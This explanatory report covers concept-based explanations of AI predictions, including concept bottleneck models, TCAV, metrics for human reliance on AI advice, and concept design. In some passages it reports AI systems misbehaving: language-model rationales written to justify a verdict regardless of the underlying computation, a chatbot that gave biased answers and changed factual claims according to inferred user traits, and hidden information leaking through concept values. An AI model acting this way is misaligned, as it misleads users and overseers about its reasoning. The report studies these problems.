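# Concept explanations in high-stakes decisions: design, trust and accountability

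## What is a concept explanation, and what would it mean to trust one correctly?

A concept explanation accounts for an AI system's prediction in terms of properties that people can name and recognise, which researchers call concepts. For a dermatologist examining a skin lesion, one such concept is asymmetric pigmentation. For someone who suspects an email is fraudulent, concepts include time pressure and a request to open an attachment. Most systems that classify images or text are neural networks, which turn the input into thousands of numbers and combine these through many layers of arithmetic to produce an answer. The numbers in between mean nothing to the person who has to act on that answer. A concept explanation lists the concepts that the model detected in the input, or the ones that it used to reach its answer.

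Designers hope that users who see this list will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Whether they do depends on how the system produces the list and how people act on it, and each topic has its own technical vocabulary.

### Building the explanation into the model

One way to obtain a concept explanation is to build a model that computes its answer from concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea, which earlier researchers had tried for recognising faces and animals before ordinary neural networks became more accurate. The model has two parts. An encoder, g, takes the input x and computes a value for each concept on a fixed list. A predictor, f, takes those concept values, c, and computes the answer, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). The concept values are called a bottleneck because the input can affect the answer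 only through them.

In the x-ray application that Koh and colleagues studied, the model grades the severity of osteoarthritis from an image of a knee. Its ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists also use to assign the grade. To build the model, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty for any difference between a unit's value and the value human annotators gave. Training therefore requires examples labeled with every concept as well as the answer, but the trained model needs only the image.

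A small case with invented weights shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model screens emails for fraud using three concepts, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and suppose the predictor is a weighted sum:

fraud score = 1.0 × urgency + 0.8 × attachment request − 1.2 × routine tone + 0.1

An email in the flat wording of an accounts department asks the reader to confirm a supplier's new bank details by noon. The encoder detects urgency and a routine tone, but no attachment request. The score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts this into a fraud probability of 0.475, just under one half, so the model labels the email legitimate.

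The user sees the label and the two detected concepts, and disagrees with one of them, routine tone, because the supplier has never written like this before. She sets its value to 0 and the system runs the predictor again. The score becomes 1.1, the probability becomes 0.75, and the label changes to fraudulent. This is an intervention, in which a user changes a concept value and the model recomputes its answer. The encoder does not run again, and the weights do not change. Whether the edit helps depends on the user's judgement. If the tone had been routine and the email genuine, the same edit would have made a correct label wrong.

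An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its arthritis grade, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not change the arthritis. So the sentence "without the routine tone, the model would have predicted fraud" describes the model's calculation, not what makes emails fraudulent.

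The example treats concepts as yes-or-no values, but many real models pass on fractions. If the encoder gives routine tone a value of 0.7 and passes that on, the score in the example becomes 0.26 and the fraud probability 0.565. The label flips, even though the screen may still show the same two concepts as "detected". Fractions can also carry information unrelated to the concept's stated meaning, a problem researchers call leakage.

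How much a user can achieve by intervening depends on how the developer trained the encoder and the predictor, and Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. In independent training, the predictor learns from concept values supplied by human annotators, while the encoder separately learns to reproduce those values from the input. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes the resulting mismatch, in which the predictor is trained on true values but receives estimated probabilities in use. Sequential training produces the same encoder, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) states formally, but removes the mismatch by training the predictor on the encoder's output, errors included. The predictor can then learn to give little weight to a concept that the encoder detects badly.

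Joint training adjusts both parts at once. It minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where the developer chooses λ. With a very large λ, the result approaches sequential training. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concept labels lose their influence on training, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network with a layer that has one unit per concept. At values in between, training can shift the model's version of a concept away from the annotators' version if that improves its predictions.

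Joint training improves accuracy on some tasks. When Koh and colleagues had models identify 200 bird species from photographs using 112 visual attributes, the jointly trained model erred on 19.9% of images, compared with about 24% for the other two schemes and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee x-rays, all three schemes did about as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. Independent training worked better with interventions. The researchers simulated a perfectly informed user by replacing predicted concept values with the annotated ones. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate because it had learned from annotated values. For a joint model with λ at 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. Its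 units were named after the clinical concepts but had drifted from their meaning, so the true values misled the predictor.

No person took part in that simulation, and a real user will sometimes "correct" a value that was right. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with human participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They trained a model independently to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using six concepts such as "time pressure", "reply request" and "operational tone". Some participants saw six boxes, blue for a detected concept and grey for an undetected one, and some of these participants could click to change a box. Others received label-only support, meaning the predicted answer with no explanation.

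### Explanations of a model that already exists

Many organisations already have a working model and do not want to rebuild it around a list of concepts. For them, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), a method that looks for concepts in a trained network, whether or not its builders had those concepts in mind.

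To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one published test, 30 pictures per concept were enough. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer produces for each picture. She then trains a simple classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector for stripes is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

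The analyst next checks whether the network's "zebra" score rises when the activations for a zebra photograph move slightly in that direction. To do this, they compute the dot product of the concept vector with the gradient, which records how the score responds to a small change in each activation. With only two activations, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The result is positive, so a little more "stripedness" raises the zebra score for this photograph. The analyst repeats this for every zebra photograph. If 80 out of 100 give a positive result, the TCAV score is 0.80.

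Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discarding any concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The remaining scores are still rather coarse. They measure how often a concept pushes the output in a given direction, not how strongly, and they describe a whole class of inputs, while a user looking at one email wants an explanation for that email.

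More importantly, TCAV, unlike the bottleneck model, gives the user nothing to change. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, they found that the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm when grading mild cases, though that sign belongs to a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to de-emphasise it, but TCAV offered no way to do so. Koh and colleagues point out that even where a direction in the activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so as to change only that concept. They also read concepts less accurately from ordinary networks than from a bottleneck, with an average error of 9% instead of 3% on the bird attributes.

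Heat maps are older and more familiar than concept explanations. They mark the parts of an input that most influenced the prediction, as bright pixels in an image or highlighted words in a text. One common method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting map shows which parts of the picture were influential, but the viewer has to work out what about those parts mattered. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts this with the questions people tend to have about a photograph, such as whether the presence of a human mattered or whether glass mattered more than paper.

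Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a heat map what a network is using. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, and checked separately whether each network was using the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then tried to judge this from heat maps. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test was small, with two kinds of heat map and an artificial task, but the workers only had to choose between two answers.

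A system can also explain a prediction by showing past cases that resemble the present one, with their known outcomes. The user has to work out how the cases are alike, and the similarity she finds may not be the one the model used.

Written rationales are the furthest removed from the model's computation. A language model can write a fluent paragraph in everyday concepts to justify almost any prediction, without drawing on the computation that produced it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a given review was genuine or why it was deceptive. The prompt already contained the verdict, so the rationale could only support it. Such a rationale may mention the same concepts as a bottleneck model's list, but removing one of its reasons doesn't show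 the user what the classifier would have done without it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports from earlier studies that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely.

### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers studied how people use autopilots and factory controllers long before anyone studied how they use neural networks. The standard reference, Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, so a user relies on a model's advice when she follows it, whether or not she trusts it.

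People tend to use automation that they trust, but other factors also affect whether they use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add the reverse case of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

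Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Lee and See give an example of each. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The ship's case comes close to what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to the system even when contradictory evidence is available.

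On this account, trust is sound when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration and distinguish it from resolution and specificity, which are also important for concept explanations. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A user who trusts a system that is nearly always right about as much as one that often fails has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular component or function rather than to the whole system.

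A concept explanation allows for specificity, because a user can trust some concepts more than others. In the invented fraud model, the encoder might detect attachment requests almost perfectly but misjudge tone half the time. A user with well-placed trust would accept the attachment concept at a glance and reread the email whenever the answer depended on tone. With label-only support, she could only decide how much to trust the model as a whole.

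Trusting a model correctly also depends on whether its mistakes have a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if errors are random and nothing marks them, a user does best to follow the model always if it is more accurate than she is, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only when she can recognise some of the mistakes. A displayed concept that is plainly absent from the email would be one sign of a mistake.

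### Two ratios

To find out whether people judge case by case, an experimenter needs to know what they would have answered unaided. Studies of human advice have long measured this by having a "judge" give a first answer, hear from an "advisor", and then give a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues adopted this procedure and defined two ratios based on it.

Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the right answer when the model's advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first keeps their answer when the advice is wrong. Both are proportions from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A person has to be able to tell good advice from bad to score high on both.

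The ratios leave out every case in which a person's first answer and the model's advice agree. If an analyst thinks an email is fraudulent, the model also classifies it as fraudulent, and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment.

Suppose a group of users meets 20 cases in which the model could correct them and 10 in which it could mislead them. When they see only the model's label, their relative AI reliance is 0.75 and their relative self-reliance is 0.40. After the designers add an explanation, relative AI reliance rises to 0.90 and relative self-reliance falls to 0.20.

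| | Cases | Right in the end, label only | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person first wrong, advice right | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Person first right, advice wrong | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 19 | 20 |

The explanation gains three right answers and loses two, so a study that reported only accuracy would make this look like a success. But users now resist the model's errors half as often as before. The net gain depends on the mix of cases. If the model had 10 chances to correct users and 10 to mislead them, the same change in behaviour would gain 1.5 right answers on average and lose 2. An explanation that simply makes people more compliant will look helpful wherever the model offers more corrections than mistakes, and harmful elsewhere. In a fraud department, the two lost answers may also cost more than the three gained ones save.

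Studies have found something close to this. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with similar examples produced higher relative AI reliance than highlighted features alone, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain, since the first could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9% and the second from 1.0% to 24.6%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

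Researchers have not agreed on what values of the two ratios are good enough. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers add the two components or divide one by the other, and a single figure can hide the trade-off shown in the table. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as following the system where it is more accurate than the human. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the person and model together to outperform either one alone.

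### What questionnaires and agreement rates leave out

Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire at the end of the session, but the answers may be a poor guide to behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge 16 hotel reviews each, half of them with wrong advice. Relative AI reliance was 39% among participants who saw the advice with the influential words highlighted and 30% among those who saw the advice alone, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Yet average trust on the final questionnaire was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without. Bogani and colleagues likewise found no difference in trust scores between groups of email users who differed in how often they caught the model's errors.

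Trust questionnaires partly predict whether people will follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed the advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with it. People who consulted the underlying evidence also tended to score lower. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A designer who tries to raise trust scores might well discourage people from checking the evidence.

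A single trust rating given after the last case cannot show which cases the person trusted the model on. A user may correctly estimate that the model is right about 80% of the time and still have no idea which predictions are wrong.

Behavioural measures can share this flaw. One of the most common is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the model's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it together with the switch fraction, which counts how often people adopt the advice after first disagreeing. It is tempting to think that a user of a model with 80% accuracy should agree with it 80% of the time. But let r be her rate of agreement when the model is right and w her rate when it is wrong. Her overall agreement is 0.8r + 0.2w, and very different users arrive at the same total. For a task with two possible answers:

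| | Agrees when model is right (r) | Agrees when model is wrong (w) | Overall agreement | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells right from wrong advice | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Agrees without regard to correctness | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Follows every error | 75% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The user in the last row agrees with the model at exactly its accuracy rate, but she accepts all of its mistakes and rejects a quarter of its right answers. She would have done better to follow it blindly, which yields 80% accuracy. The switch fraction has the same defect, because it does not distinguish switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one.

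*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement fractions and eight reported switch fractions, often as supplementary measures. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, so the values in this literature are weak evidence of how a radiologist or a fraud investigator would behave.

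The two ratios require a first answer given without advice, so they cannot be calculated when a clinician sees the model's output from the start. They also leave out cases in which the person and the model make the same mistake, even though a wrongly detected concept on the screen might have alerted the person to it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less, which suggests that such alerts are easy to miss.

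Concept explanations add a further complication, because the answer and the reasons can be right or wrong separately. Raees and Papangelis mention that Morrison and colleagues extended the ratios to account for incorrect explanations. The invented fraud model can label a genuine invoice legitimate because it wrongly detected a routine tone. If a user first suspected fraud and then accepts the label, the change counts towards her relative AI reliance, whether or not she noticed that the stated reason was false.

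## How should the concepts be chosen and shown?

The fraud model in the previous section came with its three concepts already chosen. The developer of a real system has to decide which concepts to include and where to get the training labels. They also have to decide how many concepts to show on the screen, how to handle uncertainty there, and what the user may change.

### Who names the concepts

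A concept helps a user only if she can check it against the input, so experts in her field are the natural people to name the concepts. Some professions already have a list, as dermatologists do for melanoma. For chest x-rays, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, asked a consultant radiologist to write one. The list took about 20 minutes to write and has 17 concepts covering five conditions and the healthy state. They include "mass", "enlarged heart" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where airways and vessels enter the lung). The resulting bottleneck model, XpertXAI, extends the group's earlier lung cancer detector, ClinicXAI, to several diseases.

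The researchers compared XpertXAI with a bottleneck model that learns its own concepts from radiology reports, without expert help. A radiologist scored both models' explanations for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy x-rays. XpertXAI got full marks on all the healthy x-rays and most of the cancerous ones. The other model scored well on the cancerous x-rays but listed spurious findings in healthy patients. However, one person's scores on 60 images are weak evidence. XpertXAI was also better at recovering the concepts mentioned in the original reports, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 0.842 against 0.799, but that test used the same expert phrases XpertXAI had learned from.

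Developers who explain an existing network usually take their concepts from a ready-made collection of labelled images, and the choice of collection can change the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They fitted a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

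Concept vectors varied just as much. For 32 concepts, the researchers computed one vector from each collection and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.08, even though the vectors detected their concepts reasonably well. The researchers suspect the collections differ too much in content; for example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They advise using a collection that resembles the network's training data.

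The concepts must also be ones the model can detect. An explanation that traces "bathroom" to "shower" and "screen door" implies that the network detects these fittings and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each concept and compared their scores with the network's scores for whole scenes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well images containing the target are ranked above those without it, corrected for how common the target is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For bird photographs it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its main concepts scored lower, from toilet at 39.9% down to screen door at 9.6%, so the network probably does not use screen doors to recognise bathrooms.

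These scores seem inconsistent with the 3% error on bird attributes that Koh and colleagues reported for their bottleneck model. Part of the gap comes from using error rate as the measure, because a detector that always marks a rare attribute as absent has a low error rate but is useless. Koh and colleagues also trained their whole network to detect attributes, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the output of a fixed network. The low scores are therefore better evidence about explanations added after a model is trained than about bottleneck models.

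To save expert time, a developer can ask a language model which features identify each class, filter the answers and build the bottleneck from the remaining concepts. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) warn that irrelevant concepts, and concepts that nobody could see in an image, can pass the filter and still affect the model's predictions. An expert has to read the list anyway, so this method may save little time compared with a radiologist's 20 minutes.

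Neither source helps with a factor that has no name. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes breast scans in which each feature looks benign but subtle cues still worry the clinician. A strict bottleneck cannot pass such cues to the predictor. In the paper's experiments, adding a concept bottleneck to a strong image network lowered its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a malignant case above a benign one, from 93.5% to 91.8% on ultrasound and from 82.4% to 81.8% on mammograms. On bird photographs, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.0%. Either the attributes leave out much of what separates the species, or the network detects them too poorly.

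Harmanani and colleagues' system, MedCBR, avoids this loss by predicting both the diagnosis and the concepts directly from the image. Its AUROC on ultrasound was 94.2%. A language model writes an explanation from the diagnosis, the concepts and the clinical guideline. But the diagnosis does not depend on the listed concepts, so a clinician cannot change it by correcting one.

### Who labels the training data

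Labelling x-rays with concepts takes far more work than naming the concepts. Labelling 17 concepts by hand on the 35,893 x-rays in the XpertXAI dataset would take over 600,000 judgements. Rafferty and colleagues avoided this because each x-ray came with a radiologist's written report. Their software searched the reports for the listed phrases, ignored negative mentions, and recorded each concept as present or absent. The labels therefore reflect what the radiologist wrote down, so a visible finding left out of the report counts as absent.

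Where no such reports exist, developers often label the images with a vision-language model, which has been trained on captioned images to score how well a phrase fits a picture. CLIP, a common choice, converts the image and a phrase such as "black wings" into two lists of numbers, and developers use the similarity between the lists as the label.

Debole and colleagues tested three designs of this kind on three datasets that also had human annotations. They gave every design the annotators' concept names, so that only the labelling differed. The machine's labels could differ considerably from the human ones, and a model's accuracy on its task was a poor guide to the quality of its concepts. In one example, a model that sorts photographs of celebrities by sex wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to reach the right answer, so checking only the answer would not reveal the fault.

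How much accuracy a developer gives up depends on the field. Harmanani and colleagues compared a CLIP-based bottleneck trained on human concept labels with two trained without them. One of those two, AdaCBM, adds a trainable layer to adapt CLIP to medical images.

| | Breast ultrasound (AUROC) | Mammography (AUROC) | Bird species (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concept labels | 91.8% | 81.8% | 67.0% |
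| No human concept labels | 60.0% | 70.0% | 74.3% |
| No human concept labels, adapted (AdaCBM) | 87.9% | 75.6% | 69.8% |

An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, so the unadapted model learned little from ultrasound. On birds, it beat the model with human labels, presumably because captioned bird photographs are much more common than captioned ultrasound scans. A developer can't assume that a method that works on everyday photographs will also work in a clinic.

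A few expert labels can repair some of the damage. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and Teso, 2026) proposes a method in which an expert labels all the concepts on a small share of the images. A Gaussian process, which estimates the value of a new point from labelled points near it, then extends those labels to images that the vision-language model treats as similar. With 1% of the data labelled, the concepts were more accurate than those from models that relied on a vision-language model alone. For a dataset the size of XpertXAI's, 1% would mean about 6,000 judgements.

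### How many concepts to show

Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 attributes, and some methods for explaining existing networks use more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 online workers and gave each of them an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or with ten example images for each class. Participants in the concept groups looked at ten photographs and marked which of the listed concepts they could see. The interface turned their marks into a score for each of four possible scenes, and they then said which scene they thought the network had predicted.

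| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the image that people missed | 28.3% | 39.0% | 43.2% | – |
| Errors in predicting the network's answer | 35.2% | 36.8% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, error rates were calculated by treating the scene that scored highest on each participant's marks as that participant's answer. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would give the network's answer the top score, so all of these errors came from misjudged concepts. The advantage over example images is small compared with the spread in participants' scores, which typically differed from the group average by 22 to 30 percentage points.

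The participants also saw how often explanations of different lengths gave the network's answer the top score, then chose the length they preferred. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts. That limit rests mainly on stated preference, since people predicted the network's answer about equally well with 8 concepts as with 32, and nobody did the task with more. They also had to judge every concept themselves, which is harder than checking a short list of detected ones. XpertXAI shows users only the two highest-scoring concepts.

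One way to shorten a list of concepts is to merge near-duplicates. *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024) describes a forerunner of XpertXAI for which a radiologist picked out 28 phrases from 100 reports, including both "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The model's top-scoring concept captured 27.3% of the concepts in the reports. After the radiologist grouped the phrases into six concepts, the figure rose to 97.1%. Some of that gain was inevitable, because picking one of six is easier than picking one of 28. But cancer detection improved too. When the predictor was a decision tree, the F1 score rose from 0.757 to 0.942.

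A model can also use different concepts for each image. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on random subsets of the concept list so that it would work with any subset. Its input is the concept values, with zeros for any left out, followed by a mask that records which concepts are in use. If a model has three concepts and uses the first and third, the input is (c₁, 0, c₃, 1, 0, 1). Without the mask, the predictor could not tell whether a zero meant that the concept was absent from the image or had been left out.

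For each new image, an algorithm starts with the full list of concepts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the prediction most certain. On bird photographs, using six of the 28 concepts gave 76.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for all 28. In simulations, correcting a concept improved accuracy more when the set was small.

Selecting concepts for certainty is risky in high-stakes work because the algorithm may drop evidence against the answer. The invented fraud model gave the supplier's email a fraud probability of 0.475, with urgency raising the probability and routine tone lowering it. The probability falls to 0.25 if the system leaves out urgency and rises to 0.75 if it leaves out routine tone. Either way, the user sees a shorter list and a more confident answer, and can't tell that the case was close. A selective model trained on subsets would adjust its weights somewhat,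 but a designer should still show strong evidence on both sides.

*AnyBottle* (2026) uses more concepts for harder inputs. It ranks the concepts and trains the model to predict from the first few alone, so the model can stop early when an input is easy. On six image and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than earlier methods that also work without concept labels, and its accuracy stayed close to that of an unrestricted model.

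### How to express uncertainty

People who label or correct concepts are often unsure. A bird's tail may be out of view, or a shadow on an x-ray may or may not be a lesion. If the screen offers only "present" and "absent", they have to guess, and the model treats the guess as fact. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when people can enter a probability instead.

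In simulations with chest x-rays and handwritten digits, even slightly uncertain corrections improved the predictions of models trained only on definite labels much less than certain corrections did. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit, including for users whose level of doubt differed from that in the training data, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

Verbal ratings are hard to convert into numbers. The original annotators of the bird photographs marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that the number they substituted for "probably" could change the model's accuracy dramatically. In the fraud model, when the user says the email's tone is "probably" routine, the label is fraudulent if the system converts "probably" to 0.8 but legitimate if it uses 0.95.

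A single rating also doesn't show which options the person is unsure about. An annotator may be unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it is not round. When the researchers assumed that this doubt applied to every possible shape, corrections became much less useful.

They therefore built an interface in which people select the plausible values and drag a bar to give each a probability. 89 online workers each used it to describe 28 concepts in two bird photographs. Most were reasonably well calibrated: what they called 70% likely was true about 70% of the time. However, easy zeros for rare colours such as purple make the calibration look better. The workers tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and they often rounded to 0 or 100%.

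When the researchers entered these answers as corrections, some fixed wrong predictions and others made right ones wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The test was hard because the models had misclassified about half of the photographs beforehand. Still, the result counts against letting every human edit automatically override the model. Collins and colleagues suggest that systems should learn when to trust a correction and adjust for how well calibrated each user is.

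### What the user may change

Selective concept models let users choose which concepts the model uses, as well as correct them. For instance, a user could exclude a person's sex from a prediction without retraining the model. Barker and colleagues showed 30 online workers 30 bird photographs each and asked them to tick the concepts relevant to identifying the species. Their choices varied widely, and selections for the same photograph differed by 9.6 concepts on average.

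The model was less accurate when it predicted from the concepts people had picked than from the same number picked at random. People favoured general properties such as shape and bill length, and rarely chose "nape color", which some said they struggled to understand. The participants were not necessarily bird experts, and a concept that is uninformative to the model may still help a person. But the result suggests letting the algorithm propose a set of concepts and the user adjust it, with a warning when an adjustment reduces accuracy.

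An option to exclude a concept, such as a button marked "ignore sex", can also mislead users into thinking that the concept no longer affects the model's output. Barker and colleagues point out that other concepts may correlate with the excluded one and carry the same bias, and that the excluded concept has already influenced the model's weights during training.

### A readout for chatbots

With a chatbot, the concepts can describe the user. Chatbots adapt their answers to who the user seems to be, usually without telling them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, which displays the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, with a confidence percentage for each.

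To find these estimates inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot, the researchers had language models play users with assigned attributes and write 13,900 conversations. They added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and recorded the chatbot's activations at the last word. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to separate one group of users from the others, much as TCAV separates pictures of striped things from random pictures. The best probes correctly classified 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training. The generated conversations also limited which user categories the probes could cover. The researchers dropped the non-binary category because its conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

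TalkTuner also gives users the control that TCAV lacked. A user can fix an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot rewrites its answer. The system does this by adding a concept vector to the activations in ten of the network's layers while the chatbot writes. The vector comes from a second set of probes, which the researchers trained on activations at the end of the user's message. These probes were slightly worse than the display probes at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers. In a test with 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 matched the altered answers to the right type of user 93% to 100% of the time with the second set, compared with 80% to 93% with the display probes. The best vector for displaying a concept may therefore not be the best one for changing the answers.

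Changing an attribute could also change the factual claims in an answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They tried a plain chatbot, a version with the dashboard, and a version with both the dashboard and the controls. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the probes' scores on invented conversations. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

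Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, often by changing an attribute. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's estimates of them (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00). However, seven worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to watch the chatbot classify them.

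Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly. That is a weak basis for trusting its advice, because a chatbot can guess a traveller's age correctly and still be wrong about the flights. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because users see on the dashboard how accurately the chatbot has described them and extend that judgement to all its other answers.

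## Does the explanation describe what the model computed?

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what the model computed. A concept list can be short, clear and correct for the input and still be unfaithful. A user who spots a wrong concept may lose trust in the system, but an unfaithful list may contain only correct concepts.

In a bottleneck model, only the step from concepts to the answer is easy to inspect. The encoder that produces the concept values is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

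### How a concept value can carry hidden information

Suppose a fraud model displays a concept as "present" whenever its stored value is above 0.5, but passes the exact value to the predictor. To keep the arithmetic simple, let it use a single concept:

fraud score = 10 × urgency − 7.5

Two emails arrive, and both press the reader to pay today.

| | Stored value | Shown on screen | Fraud score | Fraud probability |
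|---|---|---|---|---|
| First email | 0.55 | Urgency: present | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Second email | 0.95 | Urgency: present | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The explanations are identical but the answers are opposite. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if 0.55 meant that the first email was less clearly urgent, the predictor could reasonably use the difference. But suppose the first email quotes an order number, and the encoder's urgency value drops whenever an email contains one. If urgent emails with order numbers were usually genuine in the training data, the predictor can learn to treat a middling urgency value as a sign of a genuine email. The order number then determines the answer without appearing in the explanation.

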